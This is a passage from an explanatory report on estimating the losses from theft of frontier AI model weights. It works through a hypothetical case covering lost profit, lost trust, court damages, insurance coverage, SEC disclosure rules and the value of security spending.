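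The early reactions were mixed, and they don't show how many customers left. *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes a manager at the American IT company Presidio who called the loss of control "extremely scary". But Hugging Face's chief executive saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI. Within a week, much of the argument had moved on to whether the government should restrict downloadable models.

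No published study appears to have measured the effect on OpenAI's sales, renewals or prices, and nothing similar seems to be available for Mercor's clients beyond Meta's suspension. This does not mean there was no effect. OpenAI has no reason to publish bad renewal rates, and its shares did not trade publicly in July, so there was no stock-market reaction to measure.

Even with its records, an expert would struggle to find a company to compare it with. PYMNTS's *Meta Model's Hack Mirrors Previous OpenAI and Anthropic Security Breaches* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar incidents by early August. A customer who wanted a developer with a clean record had fewer places to go, and an expert could no longer use the rivals' sales to estimate what would have happened without a loss of trust. If customers trusted all three developers a little less, comparing their sales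 would not reveal that shared loss.

The date is unclear too, because OpenAI's disclosures came in stages. In September it said it had notified "dozens of third parties" whose websites or services its models might have affected. In *OpenAI's security fiasco explodes*, Marcus (2026), a harsh critic of the company, accused it of acting too slowly. A study that used July as the only event date would count customers who left in October as normal turnover, even though the September news might have driven them away.

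### The worked case

In the worked case, suppose the developer loses 2 per cent of its revenue for twelve months because customers trust it less. Its revenue is $1.0 billion a month at a margin of 50 per cent, so the lost contribution is 2% × $1.0 billion × 0.5 × 12 = $0.12 billion. The 2 per cent must exclude customers who moved to the taker's copy, because the lost-profit estimate already includes them.

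No measurement supports the 2 per cent. Twelve months is longer than most studies of consumers would suggest, but it is reasonable if most of the revenue comes from businesses with annual contracts. The next table shows how much the result depends on these assumptions.

| Assumption | Lost contribution |
|---|---|
| 2% of revenue for three months | $0.03 billion |
| 9% at first, fading steadily to nothing over three months | $0.07 billion |
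| 2% of revenue for twelve months (worked case) | $0.12 billion |
| 2% discount to every customer for twelve months, with no sales lost | $0.24 billion |
| 10% of revenue for twelve months | $0.60 billion |

The calculation also assumes that revenue stays at $1.0 billion a month after the free model arrives on 1 July. If the free model halves the developer's revenue from then on, the developer has less revenue to lose from customers' distrust. Losing 2 per cent would cost $40 million over the first four months and another $40 million over the following eight, or $80 million in total.

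Slow renewals have the opposite effect. Suppose all customers have annual contracts that expire evenly through the year, and 4 per cent of them refuse to renew for another year because of the theft. An average of about 2 per cent of revenue is missing during the first twelve months, which gives the same $0.12 billion. Because many of those customers leave late in the year, their absence costs about another $0.12 billion in the second year if revenue would otherwise have held steady.

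An event study could not confirm any of these figures. If the developer were listed and worth $200 billion, a loss of $0.12 billion would be 0.06 per cent of its value. If its share price typically moved by 4 per cent a day, a one-day fall would have to be about 130 times that size to stand out.

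## Combining the figures for a court, an insurer or a board

The main figures for the worked case add up to $2.32 billion, but no company lost that amount. The sum mixes profit the developer failed to earn, development costs the taker avoided and the price of a licence that the two companies never agreed. An expert can add figures only if they measure different harms to the same company.

| Figure | Amount | What it measures | Part of the developer's loss? |
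|---|---|---|---|
| Lost profit | $0.38 billion | Diverted sales and price cuts | Yes |
| Lost trust | $0.12 billion | Customers who left out of distrust | Yes |
| Response costs (assumed) | $0.05 billion | Investigators, lawyers, emergency security work | Yes |
| Total | $0.55 billion | The developer's loss | |
| Avoided development cost | $1.67 billion | The taker's saving | No |
| Reasonable royalty | $0.10 billion | The price of a licence | No |

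Response costs should include only extra spending. If the developer had already planned a security upgrade for the following year, the theft caused only the cost of doing it early.

A US court can sometimes add avoided cost to lost profit, as the appeals court did when it checked the award in *Motorola v. Hytera*. But both figures must be based on the same account of what would have happened without the theft. Lost profit is calculated on the assumption that the taker would not have been selling an equal model between March and July, and avoided cost on the assumption that it would have paid to build one.

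Both assumptions hold for a company that would have spent the $1.67 billion and finished its model after July, and that company could owe $2.05 billion. However, few companies would spend that much on a model if an equally good one was going to be free before they finished.

The royalty replaces the other measures because it treats whoever took the model as a licensee, and a licensee that has paid its fee may keep the customers it wins.

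### Counting the same loss twice

A company's share price reflects the profits that investors expect it to earn. If the developer is worth $200 billion and its shares fall by 0.5 per cent on news of the theft, shareholders lose $1.0 billion. If investors foresaw the $0.55 billion in lost profit, that fall already includes it, along with any other harm they fear. Adding the two figures to report a loss of $1.55 billion would count the lost profit twice.

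Lost customers are easy to count twice because sales records don't include the reason they left. In the worked case, 12 per cent of revenue is lost in each of the first four months, 10 per cent to the copy and 2 per cent to distrust. An expert who blamed distrust for the whole 12 per cent and then added 10 per cent for the copy would overstate the loss by $200 million over the four months.

Even the worked case has a small overlap. The lost-profit figure applies the 5 per cent price cut to every customer who did not move to the copy, including those who left because of distrust and so no longer paid anything. Correcting this would take $4 million off the total.

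Development cost overlaps with the profit the developer expected to earn from it. The developer spent $2.0 billion before the release and expected to recover it from customers through a contribution of $0.5 billion a month. If a theft destroyed all four remaining months of contribution and the taker paid the developer $2.0 billion, the developer would be as well off as if the theft had not happened. If the taker also had to pay the development cost, the developer would have got its model for free.

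### In court

A court asks which losses the law allows and which the owner has proved. The $0.38 billion is the most likely to be accepted, since the taker's sales records and the developer's price lists can support it. The $0.12 billion assumes a 2 per cent loss of revenue that no measurement supports, so a judge might well exclude it unless the developer could name customers who had left because of security concerns. Without it, the developer would be asking for $0.43 billion.

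If the developer also sues for copyright infringement, it can recover the profit on each lost sale only once. A sentencing judge calculates loss under separate rules, and the resulting figure does not bind a civil court.

### What insurance covers

An insurer asks whether the policy covers the loss, and a developer would probably find that most of it is uninsured. Cyber policies mainly cover the cost of dealing with an attack. According to a guide to its own policy wording, the British insurer Beazley covers the cost of restoring data from backups, including staff overtime for that work, but not the value of lost data that nobody restores. A developer whose weights are stolen still has the file, so it has nothing to restore.

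Business-interruption cover may not help either, since it normally pays when systems stop working. The developer's service keeps running while its customers leave.

The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) cites a list, from the association of US insurance regulators, of risks that cyber policies may cover, including theft of trade secrets and damage to reputation. But according to the website Cyber Learning Hub, most cyber policies may pay to investigate a theft of trade secrets but typically do not pay for the lost competitive value. The site is not an authority on insurance, though Beazley's guide is consistent with what it says.

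Other policies are unlikely to fill the gap. *Insurers Take Steps to Reduce Silent Cyber Exposure*, a commentary by the law firm Hinshaw, quotes an exclusion for "any amount pertaining to the value of such Data". General liability insurance pays when somebody else sues the policyholder, so it would matter if customers sued the developer over their leaked secrets. However, Bloomberg Law's *Untested in Battle* describes a standard exclusion for damages arising from access to confidential information, including trade secrets. Policies also commonly exclude war, and an insurer might try to apply that exclusion to a theft by a foreign intelligence service.

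Intellectual-property insurance usually pays the legal costs of defending or bringing an infringement claim. It could help the developer to sue but would not replace its lost profit. A developer that wanted cover for the weights would have to negotiate it and probably agree a value with the insurer in advance. The insurer would then face the same problem as a court, because different valuation methods give different figures.

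The taker's insurance may not pay either, so a developer suing a start-up should not assume that an insurer will cover the damages. IPWatchdog's *Understanding Insurance Coverage for Intellectual Property Claims* (2019) describes *Lemko v. Federal Insurance* (2014), a dispute over cover for alleged theft of confidential material, in which the insurer relied on an exclusion for claims arising from misappropriation of trade secrets.

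A hypothetical policy shows how large the gap could be. It covers all $50 million of response costs and three months of income lost through damage to reputation, and the developer bears the first $5 million. The lost income comes to $30 million, so the insurer pays $75 million, or about 14 per cent of the $0.55 billion. If whoever took the model later compensates the developer in full, the insurer can normally claim its $75 million back, so the developer is not paid twice for the same loss.

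### When a listed company must disclose a theft

Companies listed in the United States use Form 8-K to disclose important events between their regular financial reports. Under Item 1.05, a company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, rather than within four days of the theft. The company may not delay that decision unreasonably.

Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and there is no fixed dollar threshold. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11 per cent. A loss of $0.55 billion would be about 3 per cent of that quarter's revenue but about 30 per cent of its adjusted operating profit of roughly $1.85 billion.

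The loss in the worked case is spread over a year. About $0.365 billion of it falls in the first three months, which would be 20 per cent of the same quarterly profit, and an investor would probably want to know that. Theft of a developer's best model could also be material without any lost sales, because investors pay for the company's lead over its rivals.

The company has to describe the likely effect on its business but does not have to give a dollar figure. Microsoft reported under Item 1.05 in January 2024 that intruders had read some employees' e-mails, and added in March that they had reached some of its source code. Microsoft did not estimate the loss in either filing.

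The US Attorney General can delay a disclosure that would endanger national security or public safety. F5, an American networking company, learned in August 2025 that hackers working for a foreign state had taken source code from its systems. It disclosed the theft in October, after the Justice Department had approved a delay. The theft of frontier weights by a foreign state might well qualify for a delay too, so investors could learn of it weeks after the board did.

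The rule may not last in its present form. In May 2025 a group of banking associations asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, to rescind it, arguing that public disclosure conflicts with confidential reporting to the authorities (summarised by LexBlog). In April 2026 five associations repeated the request and asked the SEC, if it keeps the rule, to narrow it and protect companies that make forward-looking statements about an attack (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*).

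The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, has begun a wider review of disclosure rules. In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), he said its goal was to require disclosure of material information and not immaterial information. A theft that cost a fifth of a quarter's profit should count as material whatever happens to Item 1.05. Lawyers still expected the SEC to scrutinise companies' statements about cyber risk, according to Bloomberg Government's *Companies Weigh AI Cyber Risks in Disclosures to Atkins' SEC* (2026).

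### How Anthropic described the risk to investors

A company that sells shares to the public must also describe risks that have not yet caused a loss. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words in the risk section of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its November listing, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

*The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic said outsiders had tried to copy, distil, extract or reverse-engineer its models and might continue to do so. It said this could make its products less distinctive, let competitors launch cheaper ones and spread Claude's capabilities without its safety controls. Anthropic also called model weights high-value targets for state-sponsored espionage.

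Lost distinctiveness and cheaper competitors would appear in a lost-profit estimate as diverted sales and price cuts, but Zhou's summary contains no dollar figure for either. That is normal for a prospectus, in which lawyers list what could go wrong without saying how likely it is. Mowshowitz calls such filings "mostly repetitious boilerplate". The warning shows that Anthropic recognises the risk, but it can't support a particular estimate of the loss.

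### What prevention is worth to a board

A board setting a security budget needs the expected loss. If the developer in the worked case has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing $0.55 billion, its expected loss is $27.5 million a year. The 5 per cent is an assumption, because there are no confirmed thefts from which to calculate a rate. A 1 per cent chance would give $5.5 million and a 20 per cent chance $110 million.

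The $0.55 billion also applies only if the thief sells access. A board should average the losses across the possible outcomes, weighted by probability. The probabilities below are invented, and each loss includes $0.17 billion for lost trust and response costs.

| What the taker does | Chance, if a theft happens | Developer's loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never uses the weights | 60% | $0.17 billion | $0.102 billion |
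| Sells access, as in the worked case | 30% | $0.55 billion | $0.165 billion |
| Posts the weights online | 10% | $1.33 billion | $0.133 billion |
| Average | | | $0.40 billion |

With the same 5 per cent chance of a theft, the expected loss falls to $20 million a year. A third of that loss comes from the one theft in ten that ends with the weights being posted.

Using the simpler $27.5 million figure, a safeguard that halves the chance of a theft is worth $13.75 million a year. Better detection could be worth about as much, even if it prevented no thefts. If it let the developer get an injunction after one month instead of four, the lost profit would fall from $380 million to $95 million, which saves $14.25 million a year on average.

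Prevention can cost far more than this. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026), Anthropic told investors in the prospectus that it had put off pre-training a new model to better protect its weights from theft.

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described what was probably the same delay. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that it would last at least six weeks, that no particular incident had prompted it, and that Anthropic had moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models. Amodei said he might extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

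In the worked case, if a new model would earn 20 per cent more than the old one, which is an extra $0.1 billion of contribution a month, releasing it six weeks late would cost about $0.14 billion. To recover that, the better security would have to remove the whole $27.5 million annual risk for five years.

Anthropic's real numbers will differ, and it also wanted the time to improve its models' alignment, meaning how reliably they behave as intended. Still, a company that cared only about a private loss of this size would probably not have waited. Anthropic may expect a much larger loss or give weight to harm to other people.

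Investors do not seem to have minded. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. However, a single day's movement in such a volatile share is weak evidence.

The $27.5 million leaves out harm to others. If a theft had a 1 per cent chance of leading to an attack that cost the public $100 billion, the expected public harm would be $1 billion per theft, or $50 million a year at a 5 per cent annual chance of theft. That is nearly twice the developer's expected loss. The true figure could be much lower, because a free model with the same dangerous abilities would arrive in July and the theft would only bring the danger forward by four months, or much higher for a model that no one was about to match.

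Insurance might not cover the difference. Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The warning was about AI incidents in general rather than theft, but a stolen model without its safeguards could cause such an incident.

Justified security spending can therefore exceed the expected private loss. A government that weighs public harm could reasonably require the developer to spend more than it would choose to. The developer may also have selfish reasons to spend more. It could bear some of the cost of public harm through lawsuits and regulation, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) lists liability and regulatory costs among the consequences Anthropic described. A small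 company might also pay well above the expected loss to avoid a theft that would bankrupt it.

### A checklist for published estimates

Anyone who reads that a stolen model cost its developer some number of billions can ask these questions:

- Whose money is it: the developer's, the taker's or the public's? A headline may call any of them "the loss".
- What did the taker get, and what did it do with it? An estimate for weights on sale to the public does not fit weights that nobody has run, or a model distilled from answers.
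- What would have happened otherwise? The estimate should allow for competition, price cuts and new releases that were coming anyway.
- When does the loss end? Profit from the model's whole commercial life is too much if rivals would have matched it in four months.
- Is it revenue or profit? Diverted sales cost the developer only its margin on them, while a price cut comes entirely out of profit.
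- Do the parts overlap? The likeliest culprits are a fall in share value, customers who appear under two headings, and development cost.
- Has a theft happened? An expected loss of $27.5 million a year and a loss of $0.55 billion can describe the same risk.
- Which assumption matters most, and what supports it? In the worked case, the choice of measure for the lag of free models alone changed the lost profit about fiftyfold.
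- Who made the estimate, and for what? A plaintiff gains from a high figure and a defendant from a low one. A figure without a published method deserves little weight, whoever it comes from.
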